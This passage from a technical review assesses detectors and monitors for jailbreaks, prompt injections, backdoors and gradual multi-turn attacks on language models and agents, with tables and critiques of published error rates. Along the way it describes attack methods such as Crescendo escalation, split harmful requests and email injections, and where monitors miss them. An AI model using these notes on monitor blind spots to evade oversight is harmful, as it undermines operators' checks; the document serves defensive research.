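| Llama 2 7B | 0.887 | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.990 |
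| Llama 2 13B | 0.890 | 0.921 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.171 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.863 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.047 | 0.937 | 0.303 | 0.888 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.708 | 0.895 | 0.491 | 0.830 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.771 | 0.747 | 0.472 | 0.822 |

The AUROC of 0.047 for Vicuna 13B is far below chance. In about 95% of pairs, the model was more confident after the attack than after the ordinary prompt, the opposite of the pattern the detector relies on. Reversing the rule would not solve the problem, because some hand-written jailbreaks on the same model had an AUROC of 0.66 in the original direction. AutoDAN may have pushed Vicuna past the point where refusing and complying are similarly likely.

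This reversal probably also helps explain why Single Pass Detection could catch AutoDAN on Vicuna after training on it, but not after training on GCG. Unlike a fixed threshold on one number, a classifier with 250 inputs and labelled examples can learn that one attack raises confidence and another lowers it.

The added instruction corrects most of these reversals, but the error rates remain high. For AutoDAN attacks, Chen and colleagues report a detection rate of 93% with 13% false positives on Llama 2 7B, 68% with 23% on Vicuna 7B, and 87% with 44% on Guanaco 13B. The method also needs labelled attacks, since they chose the temperature using training data.

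The detector adds almost no time. A test run took 396 seconds with it and 394 without it. However, the instruction does change the model's answers. On one automated comparison of answer quality, the model's win rate rose from 9.4% to 19.6% with the instruction, while on another its score fell from 0.5 to 0.4. An operator should therefore test the instruction like any other change to the product.

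Another version replaces the written instruction with a set of vectors, trained so that ordinary prompts produce confident first tokens and attacks do not. On Vicuna 7B, it raised the AUROC from 0.796 to 0.997 for AutoDAN, which was in the training data, and from 0.863 to 0.931 for Cipher, which was not. Only someone who can feed vectors directly into the model can use this version.

### Backdoors that make a model too certain

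A backdoor can produce the opposite symptom, a long run of output in which the model is almost certain of every token. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for these runs and calls them sequence locks.

A backdoored model assigns high probability to its target sentence because training repeats that sentence so often. Suppose an attacker puts the same target sentence in 10% of a 10,000-example training set, and the model trains for three rounds. It is then trained on that sentence 3,000 times and on each clean example three times, so it learns to reproduce the sentence almost perfectly. In normal text, the top probability drops wherever several continuations are reasonable.

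As the model writes, ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a top probability above 0.99. If the count exceeds 10, it raises an alarm and stops the reply. It needs no attack examples or second model. It uses just the top probability at each position, so it could run on an interface that returns only the log-probability of the most likely token. In one test, it increased the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

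Wang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek 7B, with triggers that included rare words, a particular sentence structure and a biblical style. In the main tests, the planted output was a command that downloads and runs a program. Detection averaged between 94% and 99.8% across the triggers for every combination of model and dataset.

False positives varied much more. On UltraChat, a collection of general conversations and the closest of the three datasets to everyday use, they averaged between 3.8% and 6.0%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen averaged 18.6%, and individual settings reached about 25%. The highest figure in the main tests was 27.6%, for DeepSeek on another set of questions. Replies in these tests were at most 50 tokens long. A 500-token reply has many more chances to contain a harmless run of 11 confident tokens, so the false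 positive rate could be higher in ordinary use.

The researchers suspect that Qwen was trained on CommonsenseQA or similar text, which would make it unusually confident in the answers. Yet they also conclude, from a separate test on training examples, that familiarity with the text does not affect ConfGuard. False positives in that test were mostly low but reached 32.4% in one setting, so their first explanation seems more plausible. Any text that a model has memorised, such as a software licence or a famous poem, could trigger the alarm, and so could a long passage that the user has asked it to copy.

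The method also applies only to backdoors that make the model recite a fixed text. The researchers counted an attack only if the reply contained the complete target text. A model that answers in rhyme whenever it sees "copper teapot" can write a different rhyme each time, so it may not produce a locked sequence.

### Reading predictions at the middle layers

The output probabilities come from the last layer, but a monitor with access to the model can also estimate what the model would predict at an earlier one. The usual tool is the logit lens, which multiplies the hidden state at a middle layer by the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into logits. Softmax then gives a provisional distribution over the next token, skipping the remaining layers. The result is approximate because the middle layers do not necessarily represent information in the same form as the final layer.

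In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to every token of a prompt at eight layers. This gave them a series of entropies for each layer, with one value per token. They then compared how well the average of the series and its trend separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones.

The entropies 6, 5, 5.5, 4 and 3 have the same average, 4.7, when their order is reversed, but the two series have opposite trends. The researchers measured monotonicity as the share of steps that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is down, the first series scores 3/4 and the reversed one 1/4. They also used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of positions. In the first series, nine of the ten pairs fall and one rises, so τ = (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. For the reversed series, τ is +0.8.

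The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the ordinary prompts came from UltraChat and the benign part of WildJailbreak. Across the six pairings of a harmful set with an ordinary one, at a layer about 69% of the way through the model, monotonicity had an average AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 0.759 on Gemma 7B. Kendall's τ was less accurate on the first two models but more consistent across models, with averages between 0.75 and 0.80 on all three.

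The researchers conclude that the trend is informative and the average mostly is not. In their main comparison, UltraChat against AdvBench, average entropy at that layer had an AUROC of 0.67 on Llama, against 0.97 for monotonicity. Their appendix weakens this conclusion, even though its comparison is only approximate. At the last layer tested, the plain average reached 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen, not far below the best trend measure. The comparison is approximate because no value in the appendix falls below 0.5, which suggests that each feature was scored in its more favourable direction.

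Support for the claim that the middle layers matter most also varies across models. On Llama, monotonicity had already reached 0.931 at layer 4 of 32. On Qwen, it barely fell by the last layer, and only Gemma showed a large drop.

Nikolenko and colleagues call the method training-free because they fit no classifier. But they used harmful prompts to decide which direction of change counts as suspicious, which is a fall for Llama and Qwen and a rise for Gemma. They also report the layer that performed best on average. An operator would need labelled examples to choose the direction and layer for a new model.

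### What happened with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects

A control experiment in the study changes the meaning of its main result. It kept the harmful prompts but replaced the ordinary ones with benign prompts from the JailbreakBench test collection, which resemble harmful ones in subject and wording. The average AUROC for monotonicity fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma.

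These values are below chance. On Llama, the legitimate prompt looked more suspicious than the harmful one in roughly 65% of pairs. Against StrongREJECT alone, the AUROC on Llama was 0.090, so the legitimate prompt scored higher about 91% of the time. Kendall's τ did no better, with averages of 0.351, 0.417 and 0.320.

Legitimate prompts that scored as suspicious included "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste" and a request for advice on approaching immigration authorities after overstaying a visa. A nurse might ask the first question, and a worried traveller might ask the second. Other prompts in the set are less innocent, including a request for an email asking people for their login details.

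Nikolenko and colleagues call the result a diagnostic, not a failure. They argue that most real traffic consists of routine requests, which the signal separates well. They also accept that the signal reflects how a prompt is constructed, not whether it is harmful. The second point seems right, and it limits the first, because a hospital or legal advice service receives sensitive questions all day. For such an operator, the control is closer to normal traffic than UltraChat is.

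The attack prompts used here, from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, are plain harmful requests with no role-play, suffix or other wrapper to get them past a model's training. The researchers did not check whether any prompt produced a harmful answer. The Llama and Gemma versions they tested were base models, which have not had the later training that teaches a model to refuse, so on at least those two models the signal cannot be a trace of safety training being overcome. The experiment measured how requests from three harmful collections differ from two collections of ordinary prompts, although the paper's title describes this as detecting jailbreaks.

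That difference may have a mundane cause. Many harmful test prompts are a single short command, such as "Write a script that…", and the later words of a sentence are usually easier to predict, so entropy would fall along the prompt. In a longer message, entropy can rise again at the start of each new sentence. The legitimate prompts quoted from JailbreakBench are also short commands, which would explain why they looked harmful. This explanation is untested because the researchers leave comparisons with prompt length, vocabulary and topic to future work. Matching the two groups by length and sentence form and measuring the AUROC again would be a simple check.

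### Ordinary reasons for a changed reading

Output probabilities also change for reasons unrelated to attacks. An operator who does not account for these changes may get many false alarms, or no alarm when there should be one.

Sampling settings are the easiest to overlook. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have an entropy of 0.83 nats at a temperature of 1 and 0.44 at a temperature of 0.5. If the serving software applies the temperature before it reports the probabilities, a low temperature chosen to make answers less varied will also lower the entropy measured during attacks, which can hide them. ConfGuard could instead raise false alarms, because a token with a probability of 0.95 and a single rival rises to 0.997 at a temperature of 0.5, which is above the alarm threshold. A host can avoid both problems by taking the logits before applying any sampling settings.

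Random sampling also adds variation. The first output distribution depends only on the prompt, but each later one also depends on the tokens already drawn, so two runs of the same prompt can give Single Pass Detection different matrices. Candogan and colleagues tested at a temperature of zero, and Wang and colleagues also always chose the most likely token, so neither set of results shows how much the readings would vary in a product that samples.

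A system prompt, the standing instruction an operator places before each conversation, can have a larger effect than some attacks. On Vicuna 7B, before any temperature scaling, the short instruction used by Chen and colleagues raised the AUROC for AutoDAN from 0.162 to 0.786. The effect also depends on the instruction's wording. On Llama 2, all four alternative instructions they tried improved detection of AutoDAN, but three made detection of Cipher slightly worse than it was with no instruction.

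Candogan and colleagues saw a similar effect on legitimate prompts. When they asked Vicuna to begin its answers with a set phrase, false positives fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. This may not be a real improvement, because the set phrase fills most of the five positions that the detector reads. A bookshop whose assistant opens every reply with "Thanks for asking!" would have the same problem, because the first tokens would be nearly certain whatever the customer had typed. The operator would have to test whether attacks still stand out, or have the detector start reading after the greeting.

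Changes to the model can reverse a signal. AutoDAN shifted first-token confidence in opposite directions on Llama 2 and Vicuna, even though Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama model. Nikolenko and colleagues warn that the direction their method treats as suspicious may also change with further fine-tuning and may need to be estimated again. A customer of a hosted model may not know when the provider has updated it. One precaution is to send the same few hundred harmless prompts every day and compare their scores. If the scores move together, the model or its settings have probably changed, and the threshold needs checking before anyone investigates individual users.

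Reasoning before the answer is the hardest of these changes to accommodate. Single Pass Detection and Free Jailbreak Detection rely on the opening of a reply, where the models in their tests began to comply or refuse. A reasoning model first writes working notes, which may open in much the same way for a recipe request and a jailbreak. The operator could wait for the first token of the answer, but by then the notes may already have determined whether the model complies, and the uncertainty that the detector measures may be gone. The published thresholds do not carry over to either position. A team using these methods on a reasoning model has to collect new attacks and new legitimate traffic, and test whether the two still differ.

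## Measuring embedding drift in a prompt and over a conversation

Many commercial models do not return output probabilities, and on reasoning models the probabilities are hard to interpret. Measuring embedding drift avoids both problems because it requires only the text and a separate encoder. A detector's results depend heavily on the reference it compares the text with, and a published test may use a reference that an operator would not have.

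### Comparing an email with its clean version

Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, describe a detector for prompt injections in email. It works in four steps.

1. The researchers build pairs of texts. They took injected emails from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft collection of attacks written by the public, and had GPT-3.5 write a clean version of each. They also generated pairs in which both texts are clean. This gave them about 86,000 pairs of each type.
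2. They fine-tune an encoder on some of these pairs, so that two clean texts get similar vectors and an injected text gets a different vector from its clean version. They tried four encoders: Sentence-BERT, a small model designed for embeddings, and the chat models Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B.
3. For each new pair, the detector computes the cosine distance between the two vectors. This is the drift score.
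4. The detector chooses a threshold from the distribution of all the scores and flags the pairs above it.

The threshold comes from a two-component Gaussian mixture, which fits two bell curves to the unlabelled scores. The curve with the lower mean represents the clean pairs, and the other represents the injected ones. The starting threshold x is the point where the two curves, each multiplied by its share of the data, have the same height:

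w_clean · f_clean(x) = w_injected · f_injected(x)

Suppose clean pairs have an average drift of 0.1 and injected pairs 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two groups are the same size, their curves cross at 0.30. If only 1% of the pairs contain an injection, the curves cross at about 0.41. When the fit fails, the software smooths the distribution and uses its peaks and valleys to separate the two groups.

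A search then adjusts the threshold with the goal of flagging no more than 3% of the clean pairs and about 50% of all pairs.

Sekar and colleagues tested the detector on 51,603 held-out pairs, 25,801 clean and 25,802 containing an injection. The table shows the share of pairs flagged in each category. "Encoding manipulation" covers odd characters and formatting, "prompt confusion" covers convoluted instructions, and "system leak" covers attempts to extract hidden settings.

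| Encoder | Clean pairs | Encoding manipulation | Jailbreak | Prompt confusion | System leak | Task override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 1.7% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 90.5% | 91.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 98.1% | 92.2% | 94.4% | 96.7% | 90.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.3% | 98.1% | 92.2% | 93.3% | 96.9% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2.2% | 98.2% | 90.8% | 94.2% | 96.8% | 90.3% |

The detector did best on attacks with strange formatting. It missed about one in ten task overrides, which can look like ordinary mail. The paper's example is a newsletter with an extra instruction at the end.

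### False-positive rates that do not add up

The abstract of *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* claims more than 93% accuracy with a false-positive rate below 3%. The paper's other figures allow a check. In a test with equal numbers of clean and injected pairs, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean pairs that pass:

accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

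Rearranging gives:

false-positive rate = 1 + detection rate − 2 × accuracy

For Sentence-BERT, this is 1 + 0.8178 − 2 × 0.9075 = 0.0028, or about 0.3%. The paper gives 1.7%.

| Encoder | Accuracy | Detection rate | Implied false-positive rate | Printed false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 90.75% | 81.78% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.32% | 94.75% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.55% | 94.45% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
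| Qwen2 7B | 95.46% | 94.52% | 3.6% | 2.2% |

Rounding cannot explain these gaps. Calculating the false-positive rates from the printed precision gives 0.3%, 4.1%, 3.3% and 3.7%, almost the same as calculating them from the accuracy. The accuracy, precision and detection rate are therefore consistent with each other but not with the printed false-positive rates.

Sentence-BERT's reported detection rates are also inconsistent. The overall rate is 81.78%, but the lowest rate in any attack category is 86.2%. An overall rate is a weighted average of the category rates, so it cannot be lower than all of them. The two sets of figures may come from different runs or thresholds.

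The average false-positive rate is just under 3% in both sets of figures (2.8% implied, 2.9% printed), but the claim does not hold for every encoder. Llama 3 is above 3% in both sets, and Mistral and Qwen2 are above 3% in the implied figures.

Llama 3's reported false-positive rate also exceeds the 3% cap set by Sekar and colleagues. They apply the cap to the mixture model's estimate of the clean group, so if the model fits poorly, the false-positive rate among pairs that are actually clean can exceed the cap. When they raised the cap to 10%, Sentence-BERT's false-positive rate rose from 1.7% to 8.1%, while its detection rate in each category rose by at most 0.1 percentage points. The missed injections probably have drift scores well inside the clean range, so a lower threshold would catch few of them.

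### No clean version in live use

The test supplied a clean version of each email. An operator in deployment has only the email that arrives, and Sekar and colleagues do not explain where the clean version would come from.

A language model could rewrite each incoming email, as GPT-3.5 did for the test. This adds a model call to every email and exposes the rewriting model to the injection. It would also make the detector partly redundant, because an operator with a reliable rewriter could give the assistant the clean text instead of the original. The drift score would still help alert someone to an attack.

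The operator could use a template as the reference for mail with a fixed format, such as invoices from one supplier, and the average vector of past messages for general mail. But a normal email may be far from that average, and the published results do not apply to this comparison.

The clean texts in the test have problems too. In four of the five sample pairs in the paper, the clean version still contains a request to email the attacker's address. GPT-3.5 removed features such as false claims of authority, scrambled characters and fake formatting, but kept the request. If these samples are typical, the encoder learned to detect these features more than the unwanted instruction, and a plainly worded injection would resemble many of the texts labelled clean.

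The amount of editing may also explain part of the result. In the prompt-confusion sample, GPT-3.5 reduced several paragraphs to one sentence. A detector could do well on such pairs by measuring how much text was removed. One test would be to shorten harmless emails by similar amounts and see whether the detector flags them.

### Zero-shot after fine-tuning

"Zero-shot" usually means that a method works on a task without training examples for it. Sekar and colleagues claim that their method needs no prior knowledge of attack types, but they also describe it as "zero-shot after the fine tuning of the encoder". They fine-tuned the encoder on roughly 12,000 labelled pairs, about 10% of a training set that contained 70% of all the pairs. These pairs came from the same collection as the test pairs and covered the same five attack categories. The results therefore show how well the detector handles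 new examples of familiar attacks, and they do not cover documents, web pages or chat.

The 50% target is also specific to the test, where half the pairs contained an injection. If only 10 of 1,000 real emails contain one, flagging half of all the emails means flagging at least 490 legitimate ones. The 3% cap should prevent this, but only if the mixture identifies the clean group correctly. A two-component mixture will fit two groups even if the mailbox contains no attacks. It might separate short notes from long newsletters and treat the newsletters as injected. Because attacks are rare in most traffic, an operator would do better to set the threshold using known legitimate mail.

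### Classifiers trained on embeddings

A classifier can work on the embedding of a single prompt, without a clean version for comparison. Ayub and Majumdar (2024) trained several standard classifiers this way in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, using OpenAI embeddings. It had an AUROC of 0.764, a precision of 86.7% and a detection rate of 87%. The study covered direct injections, which the user types, and left those hidden in documents or emails for later work.

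Classifiers like this can learn to recognise the source of a prompt instead of its intent. For example, the benchmark in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combines about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, but six of these contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A classifier that recognised the writing style of those 11 datasets could label all their prompts correctly without detecting an attack. A random split into training and test data would hide the problem, because prompts from each dataset would appear in both.

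The researchers therefore also train on all the datasets except one and test on the one left out. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) similarly keeps nine collections out of training, with a total of 10,327 benign prompts and 376 malicious ones. Anyone choosing an embedding classifier should ask for results from this kind of test, preferably with the operator's own traffic as the unseen dataset.

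The type of legitimate prompt matters as much as its source. *HoloAegis* (2026) tests a detector that keeps its encoder fixed and compares each text with reference points called anchors. With 300 anchors, its AUROC was 0.987 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, but only 0.625 on XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The XSTest score was higher, at 0.731, with only 30 anchors. Embeddings place texts about similar subjects close together, so a safe question about a dangerous subject can land near attacks.

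### Choosing a reference in a conversation

Some attacks are visible only across several messages. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of Crescendo, which starts with innocuous requests and escalates until the model produces harmful content, even though no single turn looks unsafe. A detector for this kind of attack has to compare turns, and the drift it measures can vary greatly depending on what it compares each turn with.

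Suppose message embeddings lie in a two-dimensional space, and each one is rotated 20 degrees from the last in the same direction. The cosine distance between neighbouring messages is always 1 − cos 20°, or 0.06. After four such changes, the latest message is 80 degrees from the first, and the distance between them is 1 − cos 80°, or 0.83. A detector that compares each message with the first would find this large shift, but one that compares only neighbouring messages would miss it.

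Distance from the previous turn works well for detecting sudden changes, such as an injected instruction in the middle of a routine task, and distance from the first turn for detecting gradual drift. However, an opening message such as "Hi, are you there?" is a poor reference because almost any real question will be far from it.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) also measures the distance between each new prompt and an embedding of the whole conversation before it. This is less sensitive to a poor opening message, but the prompts in a slow attack gradually become part of the reference that later prompts are compared with. Another measure is cumulative drift, the total distance travelled so far, which would be 0.24 after four changes in the example. This total can only increase, so a long, harmless conversation may end with a higher total than a short attack.

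HoloAegis instead compares two running averages of the conversation's embeddings. The fast one gives more weight to recent turns, and the slow one retains more of the earlier conversation. Suppose the conversation moves to a topic whose embedding is at right angles to the old one's, and each new turn has a weight of 0.5 in the fast average and 0.1 in the slow one. The distance between the averages is about 0.22 after one turn on the new topic and 0.43 after two. If the conversation stays there, the slow average eventually catches up and the distance shrinks, so the method can adapt to a new topic. However, an honest change of subject raises the same alarm as a dishonest one.

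An assigned task is the most stable reference for measuring drift. A shop's returns assistant has a narrow purpose, so distance from a description of that purpose is informative. A general chatbot has no assigned task, and its users can talk about anything.

### Adding up small changes

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, raises an alarm when many small deviations add up. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954. For drift dₜ at turn t, the running total is:

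Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k)

The detector keeps a running total that starts at zero. At each turn, it adds the measured drift minus an allowance k, which is the amount of drift the operator accepts per turn. The total cannot fall below zero, and the detector raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h.

The example below uses an allowance of 0.15 and an alarm level of 0.25.

| Turn | Drift | Drift minus allowance | Running total |
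|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The total passes 0.25 at turn five, which raises an alarm. A detector that flagged only individual drifts above 0.30 would not have raised one. The last turn at which the total was zero also gives an estimate of when the change began. Here that is turn one, so an analyst would start reading from turn two.

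A harmless conversation can produce the same five numbers. A customer might ask a travel assistant about trains to Lyon, then hotels, restaurants, a recipe for a dish they ate there and finally a wine to serve with it. Each question follows from the last, but the distance from the opening question keeps growing. Because the cumulative sum uses only these distances, it triggers the same alarm.

A sudden change of subject can trigger the alarm even faster. If a user's messages drift from the previous turn by 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, the total goes from zero to 0.30 in one step. Raising the allowance reduces these false alarms but also delays detection. With an allowance of 0.20, the total in the five-turn example reaches only 0.15, so no alarm sounds.

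A common choice for the allowance is the midpoint between the average drift of normal turns and of attack turns. If these are 0.10 and 0.20, the midpoint is 0.15. An attack then adds about 0.05 per turn and takes about five turns to reach an alarm level of 0.25, so a shorter attack would usually finish before the alarm.

### How cumulative sums have performed

Under certain conditions, a cumulative sum has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. Pratap and colleagues explain that this guarantee requires increments that are negative on average in normal conversations and positive on average once an attack begins. They tested whether real attacks meet this condition, using scores for the harmfulness of each turn instead of embedding distances.

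The test contained 6,000 four-turn conversations with six open-weight models, in which the attacker split a harmful goal into harmless-looking parts. The monitor raised alarms slightly less often when the attack succeeded than when it did not. It flagged 306 of the 2,526 conversations with successful attacks, a detection rate of 12.1%, and 523 of the other 3,474, or 15.1%.

Pratap and colleagues call the 15.1% a false-positive rate, but those conversations seem to be failed attacks, not legitimate use. An alarm on a failed attack can be correct, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often the monitor would flag legitimate users. The low detection rate is more informative. Splitting up the request kept each turn's score in the normal range, so the accumulated score stayed low. Embedding distances might behave differently, since the subject can change even if no turn looks harmful, but the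 test does not show whether they do.

The settings may also fail to transfer between models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed monitoring rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The cumulative-sum rule detected the planned drift in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule on another signal caught 11 and 16, respectively, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. The study concerns changes in reasoning, not attacks, but an operator who copied an allowance from another model could have the same problem.

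Warm-up periods can make a monitor useless in short conversations. One monitor in that study averages its readings over 20 turns and then ignores the first 20 averages, so it cannot raise an alarm before turn 40. The study's first planned change came earlier, at turn 34, and many customer chats would end long before that.

*SafeDream* (2026) adds an intermediate threshold to the cumulative sum. The detector scores the risk of each turn, subtracts the average for benign conversations and adds the result to a running total. When the total passes the intermediate threshold but is still below the alarm level, the system runs a second check that takes more compute. An operator could apply the same method to embedding drift, so that an ordinary change of topic triggers a second check instead of a block.

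### Flagging a conversation because of one turn

Some detectors score a conversation by its most suspicious turn instead of a running total. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes software that routes requests to different models. The software compares each user message with stored examples of jailbreaks and benign prompts, and gives higher scores to messages closer to the jailbreaks. It keeps the highest score from the conversation, so a harmless final message cannot hide a suspicious earlier one.

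The designers assume that a gradual attack must contain at least one message that looks adversarial. This assumption conflicts with the idea behind Crescendo. Pratap and colleagues' results are also a reason to doubt the assumption, although they used a different scoring method.

Any rule that flags a conversation after a single suspicious turn also raises more false alarms in longer conversations. If each turn of a benign chat had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, a ten-turn chat would have about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real turns are not independent, but longer chats are still more likely to be flagged.

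*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) measures this problem for a detector called JDPI, which flags a conversation if any of its turns scores too high. The published percentages correspond to 142 harmful conversations and 82 benign ones. When JDPI scored each turn alone, it missed 9 of the harmful conversations and flagged 42 of the benign ones, a false-positive rate of 51%. When it scored each turn together with the user's earlier messages, it missed 6 and flagged 18, which lowered the false-positive rate to 22%. That rate is still too high for JDPI to block flagged conversations automatically.

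### Learning the pattern of a conversation

A trained network can use the whole sequence of embeddings instead of a single distance. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the company Highflame that works this way. A fine-tuned encoder converts each user message into a vector, and a recurrent network combines it with a summary of the earlier turns. At each turn, the network calculates how much of the old summary to keep. A classifier estimates the risk from both the summary and the latest message, so one blatant request can trigger an alarm even without a long history.

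The researchers trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious. The test set had 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 benign conversations. DeepContext scored 0.84 on F1, which combines precision and detection rate equally. Two existing guard models, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian, scored 0.67. DeepContext needed less than 20 milliseconds on an inexpensive graphics processor.

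Very different detectors can have an F1 score of 0.84. On this test set, a detector could reach that score with a detection rate of 72% and no false alarms, or with a detection rate of 100% and 80 false alarms, which is a false-positive rate of 10%. An operator needs to see the two rates separately to know how many honest users the detector would disturb.

The attacks were also longer than the benign conversations, with a median of seven turns compared with four, so a network that carries information from turn to turn could use length to tell them apart. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) show how large such an effect can be. They generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and treated each conversation as a path through embedding space. Classifiers used the path's length, directness and other features to predict whether the attack would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.991.

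Nearly all of this accuracy came from the number of turns. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones continued to the eight-turn limit. Removing the turn count from the features made no difference, because path length contained almost the same information. Using only the first six turns of conversations with at least six turns lowered the AUROC to between 0.653 and 0.700.

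The shape of the path still carried some information, and predictions were better than chance after only two turns. But in the best six-turn configuration, the classifier detected 68% of successful attacks with a precision of 32%, which means it also flagged about 40% of the failed attacks. The test compared successful attacks with failed ones and included no honest conversations, so it cannot show how well path shape separates attackers from ordinary users.

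A detector's false-positive rate on real conversations can be very different from its rate on the benchmark used to set its threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tests several detectors that accumulate risk over a conversation. The researchers set each threshold to catch 90% of the attacks in validation data from their own benchmark, then ran the detectors on about 1,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats shared by ChatGPT users.

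A neural detector called CRA-Net flagged 11.6% of these chats. With a threshold set on a paraphrased version of the benchmark, it flagged 20%. A variant trained to ignore differences in style between families of conversations flagged none. A simpler weighted score also flagged none, but the researchers attribute this to a high threshold, so it is weak evidence that the score discriminates well. They had removed chats with known unsafe keywords, which probably excluded many of the legitimate conversations that are hardest to classify.

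### Drift in an agent's actions

An agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to read files or send email, to complete an assigned task. Its distance from that task can serve as a signal, but the steps of a legitimate job may have little in common with the job's description. An agent told to arrange a team dinner might check calendars, read a menu and enter payment details.

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) therefore trains a small network to judge the sequence as a whole. For each step, an encoder embeds the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the tool's input and the result. Four further numbers indicate whether the agent's action involves an email address or web address outside the user's known contacts and domains. The network decides whether an injection took control and labels each step as benign, the entry point, hijacked or a resisted injection. Despite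 its name, DriftNet is a classifier trained on labelled attacks.

The researchers compare it with a simple classifier that uses six surface features, such as suspicious keywords. The test set contained 1,722 agent runs on tasks that did not appear in training. The table gives the share of runs flagged.

| Type of run | Number | Surface features | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All successful attacks | 775 | 57.9% | 98.5% |
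| Agent follows the attacker to the end | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Agent obeys briefly, then recovers | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Agent obeys several steps later | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Ordinary runs | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Agent resists the injection | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Legitimate runs that resemble attacks | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |

DriftNet also identified the exact entry point in 98.7% of the attacks, so an operator knows which document to distrust and which actions to reverse. The result on resisted injections is also useful, because a detector that flags every malicious email will raise alarms even when the agent ignored the email. But the network was tested on completed logs, after any harmful action had already happened. Running it after each step might allow earlier warnings, but this was not tested.

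Changing the threshold would not correct most of its mistakes. Of the 12 missed attacks, 11 had an estimated attack probability below 0.12, and 12 of the 14 false alarms were above 0.99. In 11 of the misses, the hijacked actions were internal operations, such as freezing a card or moving an email, with no outside address that could have revealed the attack. In nine of the misses, the step labelled as the entry point contained no readable instruction, which suggests errors in the test data.

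The data also limit the result. A single model, Llama 3.3 70B, generated every run, and each run had only 3 to 11 steps. The invented users and companies in a run also often predict its label. A lookup table based only on a run's invented setting could label 86.9% of the test runs correctly, compared with 55% for always choosing the more common label. DriftNet's four additional numbers do not identify the setting, but the embedded text includes names and addresses that might. The network probably learned more than these clues, because the setting alone cannot explain how it found the exact entry point, but its error rates on real agents are unknown.

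Varied topics may make drift harder to detect in agents as well. *Quantifying Conversation Drift in MCP via Latent Polytope* (2025), which tracks drift in a model's latent space, reports an average AUROC of 0.98 but weaker results on the dataset with the broadest range of subjects.

Changing the model can cause a much larger loss. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tests a monitor that combines drift between steps, similarity to the task, token probabilities and records such as tool errors and response times. The researchers tested it on agent failures they introduced deliberately, not on attacks by an outsider. When they calibrated it on Qwen 2.5 7B and used it on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and planned failures, its AUROC was 0.527, barely above chance, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on Llama raised the AUROC to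 0.885.

The monitor's embeddings only record which three-character sequences occur in the text, so "car" and "automobile" have nothing in common. They are fast to compute, but they measure wording more than meaning. In a comparison with a language model acting as a judge, the monitor caught every case of corrupted context, while the judge caught 18%. The judge caught every case of goal drift, which the researchers describe as the monitor's weak point. A monitor can therefore be poor at detecting goal drift even when similarity to the task is one of its signals.

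## Monitoring hidden states from layer to layer

An organisation that hosts its own model can use the hidden states to measure how the model reacts to a text before it writes anything. An embedding from a separate encoder describes only the text. The methods below differ mainly in what they use for comparison: the average of normal prompts, a store of known prompts, or the model's own state before it read a document.

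### How Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting scores a prompt

Min and colleagues call their monitor Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF). It calculates a single score for each prompt in four steps.

1. It takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer and subtracts each state from the next one: δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ. On Llama-3-8B, this gives 32 difference vectors of 4,096 numbers each.
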